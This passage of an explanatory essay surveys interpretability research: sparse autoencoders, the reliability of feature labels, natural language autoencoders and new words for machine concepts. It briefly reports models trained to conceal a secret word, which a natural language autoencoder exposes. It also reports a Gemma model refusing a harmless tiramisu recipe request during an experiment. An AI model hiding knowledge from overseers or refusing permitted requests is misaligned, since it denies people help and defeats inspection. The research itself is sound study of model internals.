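where $x$ is the activation, the $f_j$ are the directions of the features, and $a_j$ is the amount of feature $j$ that is present. The number of features $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions, but for any one input almost all the amounts are zero.

The overlap works only because so few features are present at once. Suppose three features share two neurons, and their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced around a circle. If only the second feature is present, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). Later neurons that compute how far this point lies along each direction get 1 for the second feature and −0.5 for the other two. Setting negative values to zero then removes the errors. But if the first two features are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them comes out at only half its strength. On this theory,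 a network with too few neurons might use one neuron for both cats and cars, because they seldom appear in the same picture.

### Rewriting an activation as a few features

If networks use superposition, researchers have to recover the directions from the activations. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to copy the first one's activations using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. It works in two steps:

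$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step, the encoder, turns the activation $x$ into a list $z$ with one number for each feature in the dictionary. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its number in $z$ and adds up the results to get the copy $\hat{x}$. Training lowers the loss

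$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term is the copying error. The second penalizes active features, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep only the largest few numbers in $z$, for example the top 64.

The sparsity penalty can affect which features the autoencoder finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents colours and shapes. In a small version with invented numbers, the activation's first number is 1 for anything blue and its second is 1 for anything square, so a blue square gives (1, 1). If the dictionary contains "blue" with direction (1, 0) and "square" with direction (0, 1), the autoencoder can reconstruct this activation exactly by adding one unit of each. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is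 then just the penalty, 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.20.

Now suppose the dictionary has room for a third feature, with direction (0.71, 0.71), and the encoder computes

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

$$z_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

$$z_3 = \text{ReLU}(1.41x_1 + 1.41x_2 - 1.41)$$

A blue circle, (1, 0), still activates only the "blue" feature, and a red square, (0, 1), only the "square" feature. But a blue square now activates only the third feature, at 1.41. The copy is still perfect, because 1.41 × 0.71 is 1, and the loss falls to 0.14. Training therefore favours a dictionary with a "blue square" feature, although the network represents only colour and shape. The "blue" feature does not activate for blue squares, so anyone using it to check whether the network had represented the colour would wrongly conclude that it had not.

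### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The most famous result of this method came in 2024, when Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and other languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

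The researchers then held the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model ran. When asked about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas it would normally have said it had none.

The feature responds to both the bridge's Japanese name and a photograph of it, which have no tokens in common, so it isn't just detecting one word. It responds to these very different inputs because they concern the same thing, which makes it an abstraction. The amplification shows that later layers respond to this direction. But a tenfold increase takes the activation far outside its usual range, so the amplification is weaker evidence of what the feature does when the model processes an ordinary sentence about San Francisco.

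The result also doesn't show whether the direction is one of the network's own units or the sum of separate directions for bridges, San Francisco and landmarks, as "blue square" was the sum of "blue" and "square". Amplifying the sum would amplify all its parts, so the model might talk about the bridge in either case.

Removing a feature during normal processing is a gentler test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed one active feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They then ran the rest of the model and recorded how the scores of the possible next tokens changed. Removing the same feature in different contexts rarely changed the scores in similar ways, which suggests that a feature does not always push the output the same way.

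Some of this inconsistency is expected. In one task, the input contained a string of random words, "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged", and later repeated the first five, so the correct next word was "enlarged". A feature that helps the model copy whatever came next should favour "enlarged" here and a different word in the next text, so its effect on the output would change even though its role stayed the same. Features connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had orderly effects, but these usually still varied along several directions. A single successful amplification therefore doesn't establish what a feature does in general.

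### Would a random dictionary score as well?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge dictionaries indirectly. For instance, they measure how accurately a dictionary reconstructs activations, or test whether a short description of a feature is enough to predict when it will be active. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether a dictionary that does well on such tests must contain the model's true features.

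To find out, they made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them to make each activation. As in real language models, some features were much more common than others. The most common could appear in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The researchers then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features per activation.

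All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, which keeps the same number of features active for every input, recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were common ones, which makes sense because a feature that appears once in 300,000 activations hardly affects the copying error.

In an easier version of the experiment, where every feature was equally common, the fourth autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features, so the method can work under the right conditions. But one of the others accounted for about 67% of the variation while closely matching only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. Accurate reconstruction of the input is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, even when the data is built to contain superposition.

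For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with restricted ones. In one restricted version, they gave every feature a random direction and let training move it only a limited distance. It scored almost as well as the normal version:

| Test | Normal training | Directions kept near random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Copying activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
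| Predicting from a description when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a known category from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, the researchers replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit changes only the country, the model places Paris in Japan but still completes a sentence about the language of Parisians with "French".

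"Near random" is a generous description, though. The restriction was that each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction at that limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose $u$ freely, so it can give a feature a similarity of about 0.6 with whatever direction is useful. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the restricted autoencoder still had plenty of room to learn.

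When the researchers fixed the random directions completely, the copying score fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the fact-editing score fell from about 0.73 to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning the directions clearly helps, but the scores for fixed random directions are still surprisingly high, which suggests that a large enough dictionary will contain something useful for many tasks by chance.

A more radical control randomises the language model itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. In the smallest models, descriptions of features predicted their activity less well for the random copies. In the larger models, the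 trained and random versions often scored about the same.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text itself. An uncommon word such as "serendipitous" enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random layers can scramble that list while keeping it distinct from the lists for other words. An autoencoder might then find a feature for this word and the feature's description would be accurate, even though the network hadn't learned the feature, just as Othello-GPT didn't have to learn which tiles were empty. When the researchers gave the same word a new random list each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

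They also found a difference between the trained and random models that these scores did not show. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has zero entropy, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has three bits. Features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of the trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few in the random models. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages would therefore be hard to explain as something any network preserves from its input.

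A high score supports the hypothesis that a dictionary contains the network's own units only if such a score is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. These controls suggest that there is little difference, so high scores don't prove the hypothesis, though it could still be true. The controls also don't show that networks have no features, because autoencoders can miss features that are present. Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 features into their artificial activations, and most of their autoencoders failed to find them. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods and leave open whether sparse autoencoders are a good approach.

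### One network, many dictionaries

Researchers can extract very different dictionaries from the same network, which is a more direct reason to doubt that a dictionary contains the network's own units. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Larger dictionaries contained some features that smaller ones lacked. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing close to it.

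Other features in the larger dictionaries were combinations, like "blue square". The researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features to break these combinations down. It rewrote the feature for Albert Einstein as a sum of features for science, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Such sums accounted for about 55% of the variation in the directions across the dictionary, leaving the rest unexplained. Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete, that large ones contain features that can be broken down further, and that no single size suits every purpose.

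"Einstein" can be a unit even though it has parts, just as people can define a bachelor as an unmarried man and still use "bachelor" as a single concept. For a network, the question is whether later layers respond to the combination. In the network that represents blue and square, a researcher could add "blue" alone, "square" alone, and both together, and measure the effect on later layers each time. If the joint effect is always the sum of the separate effects, the network treats a blue square simply as something blue and square. If some effect appears only when both are present, there is a reason to count "blue square" as one of the network's own distinctions.

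Real features can also fail to activate when they should, like the invented "blue" feature that doesn't activate for blue squares. Researchers have found that a feature for mathematics may not activate when a more specific feature for algebra does. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features miss cases they ought to cover. They gave a language model texts that activated a feature, asked it to write similar ones, and checked whether the new texts activated the feature too. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with very accurate descriptions, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to no more than a fifth.

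Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. On average, features in larger dictionaries missed more. When a feature for harmful requests fails to activate on one, the language model may still have detected that the request is harmful, and the gap may be only in the dictionary.

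Chance also affects the dictionary, because an autoencoder starts training from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of the features in one had a close match in the other. For a small Pythia model, with about 33,000 features per dictionary, 42% did. Many of the unmatched features still had accurate descriptions. An older type of autoencoder, which uses the penalty on active features described above, gave more consistent results.

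In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at what the changing features have in common. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30%, since the model and the autoencoders were smaller and the rule for a match was looser. Most features reappeared in either almost all of the other autoencoders or almost none.

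Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters. Although individual unstable features differed between dictionaries, together they covered much the same region of activation space in each. That region therefore seems to be a property of the network, while the individual directions within it depend partly on the autoencoder's starting weights.

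Networks represent some concepts along curves or surfaces rather than single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days of the week lie on a loop, and that its activations for years, temperatures and colours also form smooth curves or surfaces. When they moved an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed gradually too, so the model uses this arrangement.

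No single direction can follow a loop, so the autoencoders covered each curve with many features that were active on different stretches of it. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and were therefore active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Different training runs can divide the same curve in different places and reconstruct it equally well, which would explain some of the differences that Paulo and Belrose found.

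Such a dictionary can leave out the most important fact about a network. Suppose someone trained a sparse autoencoder on the addition network's activations for single numbers. A dictionary with one feature for each of the 113 numbers would reconstruct these activations perfectly with one active feature at a time, and every feature would have an accurate description. But the network represents the numbers as points on circles and adds their angles. The circles are the units that explain its answers, and the list of features would not show them or the addition of angles.

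Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover such shapes by grouping features according to which tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This grouped the features for temperature and those for colour. It also produced a group nobody had been looking for, whose features tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. They call the method a workaround because many features belong to more than one structure.

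### Reading the neurons themselves

Neurons don't have this problem, because they are the same whatever method a researcher uses. Tian and colleagues point out that neurons are part of the model itself, whereas extracted features are learned approximations. A neuron also has its own threshold, which an arbitrary direction combining several neurons lacks. A ReLU neuron, for example, produces a nonzero output only when its total input is above zero.

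Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He worked on the 2020 essay about superposition and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His new essay prompted wide debate in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now believes that the famous cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

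If he is right, the neuron responds to a single category rather than two unrelated ones, and researchers didn't recognise it because they were thinking in terms of cats and cars. Researchers can check this in the same way as the wolf classifier's response to snow. If the neuron responds to V shapes in open collars and folded maps, but not to cat faces seen from an angle that hides the V, the new description is better than the old one.

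Cammarata also questions the main evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. He and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into several neurons that detect dogs, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination. He now reports that no later neuron does. He also trained a new version of the network with more recent architectural improvements but the same size and data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%.

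Shrinking the network is another test, because superposition predicts that unrelated things will share neurons when there are too few. In the smaller versions that Cammarata trained, neurons covered broader categories instead. For example, one neuron might respond to all cars, while a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. This is good evidence about one type of image classifier, but language models have to handle a much wider range of subjects.

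For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can give positive or negative outputs, and each sign counts as a separate pole. He estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

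The new figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees this as one job that branched out, but a stricter judge could count three. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its job looks broader if the weak responses count. He accepts that the percentage changes with such choices and offers it only as a rough guide. The figure would be more convincing alongside the same audit of a copy of the network with random weights, since descriptions can also fit features that training didn't produce.

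According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of what happens inside the best models that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of the addition network, called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall picture.

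Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are compatible because they measure different things. Someone can know that a neuron responds to the Titanic without knowing how the model produces the name of the ship's captain. They would have to follow the connections between neurons to learn that, and Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

The addition network's answers depended on a few directions, which were combinations of hundreds of neurons. A researcher could correctly describe which pairs of numbers activate each neuron and still not notice that the neurons together add two angles.

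## Describing what a feature means in human words

After finding one of the network's real units, researchers still have to put into words what it responds to. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so researchers usually use a language model. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect the snippets of text that activate a unit most strongly and have the language model produce a label for what they have in common, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". A second language model then tries to predict, from this label alone, how active the unit will be on each token of a text. When researchers first labelled all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL this way, in 2023, only about 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or higher on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction.

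### Labels and boundaries

One weakness of this procedure is that the strongest activations may all lie well inside the unit's boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature responds to eight tokens like this:

| Token | Activation | Begins with "b"? |
|---|---|---|
| banana | 9 | yes |
| bridge | 8 | yes |
| button | 8 | yes |
| obey | 3 | no |
| abroad | 3 | no |
| listBox | 2 | no |
| by | 0 | yes |
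| tiger | 0 | no |

A labeller who saw only the first three tokens would write "begins with b". The label fits those three perfectly, but it also covers "by", which doesn't activate the feature, and it leaves out three tokens that do. A common measure of the overlap is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|C \cap N|}{|C| + |N|}$$

where $C$ is the set of tokens the label covers, $N$ is the set that activates the feature, and the bars count the members of a set. For the first three tokens the score is 1. For all eight it is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6.

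*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this idea. It defines a concept as the set of inputs the concept covers. Each feature also has a set, the inputs that activate it, so labeling a feature amounts to claiming that its set matches the set for a human concept. A feature *detects* a concept if it is active for every member of the concept's set, even if other inputs also activate it. It *separates* the concept if it is also inactive for everything else in the data. It *approximates* the concept if the two sets nearly coincide, including on inputs outside the data. The feature in the table doesn't even detect "begins with b", because it is inactive for "by".

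Their theory also explains why some concepts have no single feature. A feature that uses ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept's members from everything else. If other concepts surround it, isolating it takes several features. In one artificial example, the best F1 score was 0.41 for a single feature and 0.89 for the inputs that activated seven features at once.

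Zhang and colleagues then tested real features on an easily checked label, the first letter of a token. They searched 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and picked, for each letter, the most selective feature among those active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these features came close to matching their letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". The features also tended to be active on tokens with the letter in second place, so "the letter near the start" is a better but still rough label. A rule for the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so an ordinary held-out test would have made the rule look more accurate than it was.

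Automatic scoring can have the same blind spot as automatic labelling. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" only follows "Hello" in the data, the label "Tom" will still get a perfect score. In an informal check of some of the paper's own features, roughly half the descriptions were perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

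*Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes one test for labels that are too broad and another for labels that are too narrow. In the first, a language model writes new examples from the label, and researchers check whether they activate the feature. The label "Tom" would fail this test if the model wrote a sentence with "Tom" but without "Hello". In the second, the model checks whether the label fits examples that are known to activate the feature.

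A simple rule may still describe a feature that fits no familiar label. Zhang and colleagues examined the tokens that activated both a feature for forms of "add" and a feature for verbs related to sorting. These tokens were words like "add", "insert" and "delete", and a simple rule described the set with an F1 score of 0.94. English has no everyday word for this set, though a programmer would recognise it as the ways of changing a list.

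### The researcher has to recognise the concept

These tests can reject a bad label, but somebody has to think of a better one. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that this makes concept detection unreliable in principle. Every method he reviews requires the user to either supply the concept through examples or recognise it from them. A limited set of examples always fits more than one concept, so the examples can't determine which one the network has.

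In network dissection, for instance, researchers find the part of a picture that activates a neuron and compare it with parts that people have already labelled. They concluded that a network trained to classify scenes had learned "airplane" because the concept helped it recognise airfields and hangars. But this method can only assign labels from a fixed list, and the best match may still be wrong. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen similarly argued that the best available scientific theory may be the best of a bad lot.

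A person who looks at the pictures instead isn't limited to a fixed list, but the same part of a picture fits many descriptions. Räz suggests that where we see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. A third method lets users define a concept with their own example pictures and random counterexamples. This gives them more control, but the examples still leave the meaning open.

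Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses, and making artificial data with labels for intermediate parts as well as final classes. Researchers could apply this to the plane example by generating images of dull grey planes without bars, and of shiny barred tubes in a factory, and checking which of them activate the neuron.

The inputs that activate a feature can't show which of two concepts it represents if both concepts cover exactly the same inputs. Every triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, so no picture of a triangle can show whether a network detects equal sides or equal angles. One network might compare lengths and another compare angles, and researchers could discover this by intervening on the earlier states that feed into the feature. An account that defines a concept as the set of things it covers misses this difference, because the two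 sets are the same. A full description of a feature therefore has to cover which inputs activate it, how the network computes it, and what the network does with the result.

### States that do a concept's work

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that even a successful label can mislead us, because the state behind it may not be a concept. He calls a state a *functional concept proxy* if it plays the same causal role as a concept in some range of tasks, but not in some task outside that range.

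Boge's first example is a network that generates pictures. Researchers identified units that corresponded to trees, and the more of these units they set to zero, the fewer trees the pictures contained. Within this task, the units did what a concept of a tree would do. But other units in such networks produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges, and the researchers improved the pictures by switching those off. A person with the concept of a bed would never think smudges were a normal part of bedrooms. Boge concludes that the network had learned which patterns of pixels go together, and that nothing in it was about beds.

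Another network learned to recognise a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. When researchers removed information about the particle's mass from the data, the network did no better than chance in one version of the task, so it had been relying on something that tracked mass. Boge is certain that it had no idea that particles scatter and decay, and thinks it would have failed at any task that required connecting mass to those processes. This is likely, given the network's narrow training, but he infers it from that training and doesn't report a test.

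Boge's definition also needs a limit on which failures count, because people misapply their concepts too, as the person in Burge's arthritis example does. Boge would answer that the failures must reveal missing or senseless links to other concepts. This is a fair demand, but a network that only draws bedrooms has few ways to show such links, so we can learn little from its smudges about a language model that can answer questions about beds. Boge expects the case for real concepts to improve as networks take in more kinds of input.

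Another reply is that the network does have concepts, but alien ones. Boge finds this contrived, because changes too small for people to notice can completely change a network's answer. In one case, adding faint noise to an image changed a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon", and the network was more confident in "gibbon" than it had been in "panda". He compares this to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive wearing a little make-up, a failure nobody would explain by saying that the officer has an alien concept of the fugitive.

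The comparison assumes that the network's category should change only when the picture changes by our standards, and someone who believes in alien concepts denies this. In some experiments, people could also predict which wrong label a network would give, which is evidence that the mistakes aren't random. But if a state has an alien boundary, the label "panda" is wrong for it, whether or not we call the state a concept.

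Boge worries mainly about science, where a network could succeed by tracking a real pattern for which nobody has a concept yet. Boge calls this case "Actually Smart Hans", in contrast to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his trainer. We could use such a network's predictions without understanding them, and any label we chose from our own vocabulary would be approximate at best.

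### Training a model to write the description

A recent method produces whole paragraphs instead of short labels, and doesn't need a list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The loss is the average error of the round trip,

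$$L = \text{average of } \lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ is the reconstructor. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing $\bar{h}$ every time gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

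An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never had an activation as input. The researchers therefore gave a Claude model snippets of text and asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both halves of the NLA on these guesses. They then rewarded the verbalizer for any text that helped the reconstructor, whether or not the text was true.

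Some of the descriptions were nevertheless useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to look for faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

They also used a description to intervene on the model. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model's line then ended in "mouse" or "house". At least part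 of the description therefore corresponded to something that affected the rhyme.

Other parts were false. Given a passage about Korean history, the NLA named a historical work that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found claims about the general theme more reliable than specific details, and they put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the training tests the wrong thing. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a text that identifies it, and a text can do that without describing it, just as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat. The formula for the loss shows why. Suppose we swap the descriptions around according to some fixed scheme $\pi$, so that activations about dogs get the text about baking and so on, and give the reconstructor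 the reverse scheme $\pi^{-1}$. Then

$$R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))) = R(V(h))$$

and the loss is exactly the same, although the descriptions are now false.

Anthropic's researchers did check for one kind of code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only a little. Odd word choices wouldn't survive translation, so the information must be mostly in what the text means. But a false statement about baking keeps its meaning in French, so this check can't exclude the possibility that Šekrst and Geld describe.

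### Carthage and the false descriptions

In August 2026, researchers tested how much an NLA depends on the guesses it starts from. They used Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and changed only the guesses, which Claude wrote. With normal guesses, their NLA reached an FVE of 0.70.

First, the researchers ended every guess with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line associated with the Roman senator Cato. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 steps in the reward stage. Next, they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the guesses. One guess compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the NLA's descriptions mentioned the city, and at the end 2 out of 1,000 did, without any affection. This was probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and praise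 for Carthage took up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

The researchers then asked Claude to write only false statements. For an advertisement for a workshop in Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. An NLA that started from such statements had an FVE of 0.33 before the reward stage, compared with 0.61 for the normal NLA. By the end it reached 0.68, close to the normal NLA's 0.70, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

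A claim is "implausible" here if another Claude model judged it false of the text that Qwen was reading. Nobody knows exactly what the activations encode, so such a claim could in theory still be true of the model's state, though this is hard to believe of so many claims. The normal NLA was not very accurate either. Its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the reward stage, while its reconstructions improved. Training seems to remove uninformative content, like the love of Carthage, but to do little about false claims.

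The researchers offer two explanations. First, a few true details may be enough. Even when Claude was making things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that started only from the final paragraph of each normal guess, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about textiles and another about exercise, the reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which subject. Both explanations could be true, but so far an experiment supports only the first.

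Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic did. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. Of its claims, 64% of those about themes were plausible, as were 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Its FVE was only 0.61, though, which is further evidence that good reconstruction and accurate description differ. We don't yet know whether an NLA for a large model would also keep giving false descriptions if it started with them.

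Tests with known answers are more informative than reconstruction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. The NLA received the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's, and its descriptions revealed the word in most cases. An NLA can therefore pick out something specific that a model isn't stating openly.

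Others have tried to change how descriptions are trained or judged. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reward a description for capturing the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of a single one. In three families of models, this slowed the growth of false claims without making the descriptions less useful. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests whether each claim in a description is true of the activation, instead of giving the whole description a single score.

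### New words for machine concepts

An NLA still has to describe everything in existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think we should coin new ones. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activity correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. It became known as the "sentiment neuron", a name that makes it easy to assume the network's category is the same as ours. Calling it "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind us that we don't yet know where the two differ.

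Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may capture the same concept as a single word. But they point out that it would be awkward to live without the word "house", and that we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse" either. This is a good reason to have the word, but it doesn't explain what the word covers. They acknowledge that people still have to learn each concept, and they think this is possible because chess grandmasters have learned some from AlphaZero.

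Researchers can create a word by adding a new token to a language model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. In one small experiment, a Gemma model wrote several answers to each question and scored them. The researchers then trained a new word, "good-M", on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were extremely good-M, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely *not* good-M. The difference is modest, but the answers help show what the word means. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one for the good-M request and refused the other request. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores.

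In a later, larger test, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven properties of answers, such as being short, flattering or wrong. Using the word closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, had another model summarise its replies, and put the summary in the prompt in place of the word. The summaries closed an average of 83% of the gap. Unlike reconstruction, this test checks whether a description has the same effect on the model as the thing it describes.

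Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained on single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers don't use "lack" this way, so even familiar words can have meanings inside a model that we wouldn't guess.

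Most of these words stood for human concepts the researchers had chosen, so the experiment mainly shows that people can teach a model a word. The closest thing to a machine concept was a new word for answers that a Gemini model considered more probable than a reference answer. Using this word with Gemma worked 67% of the time, while giving it five examples in the prompt worked 28% of the time. The researchers could use the word, but they can't learn from its success rate what such answers have in common.

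A description can also pass the replacement test even if it gets the concept's boundary wrong. The summary for the "wrong answer" word was an instruction for Gemma to reply with something like a randomly chosen word or random characters. It closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself. Random characters are a wrong answer to most questions, but someone who learned the concept from that summary wouldn't recognise "Sydney" as a wrong answer to a question about Australia's capital.

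## Abstractions copied from people and abstractions found without them

Most labels that researchers give to a language model's features are ordinary words, and some fit well. This may be because some distinctions reflect real divisions in the world, so anything that learns enough about the world arrives at them. Or the model may have copied the distinctions from the people who wrote its training text.

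### Human concepts from human text

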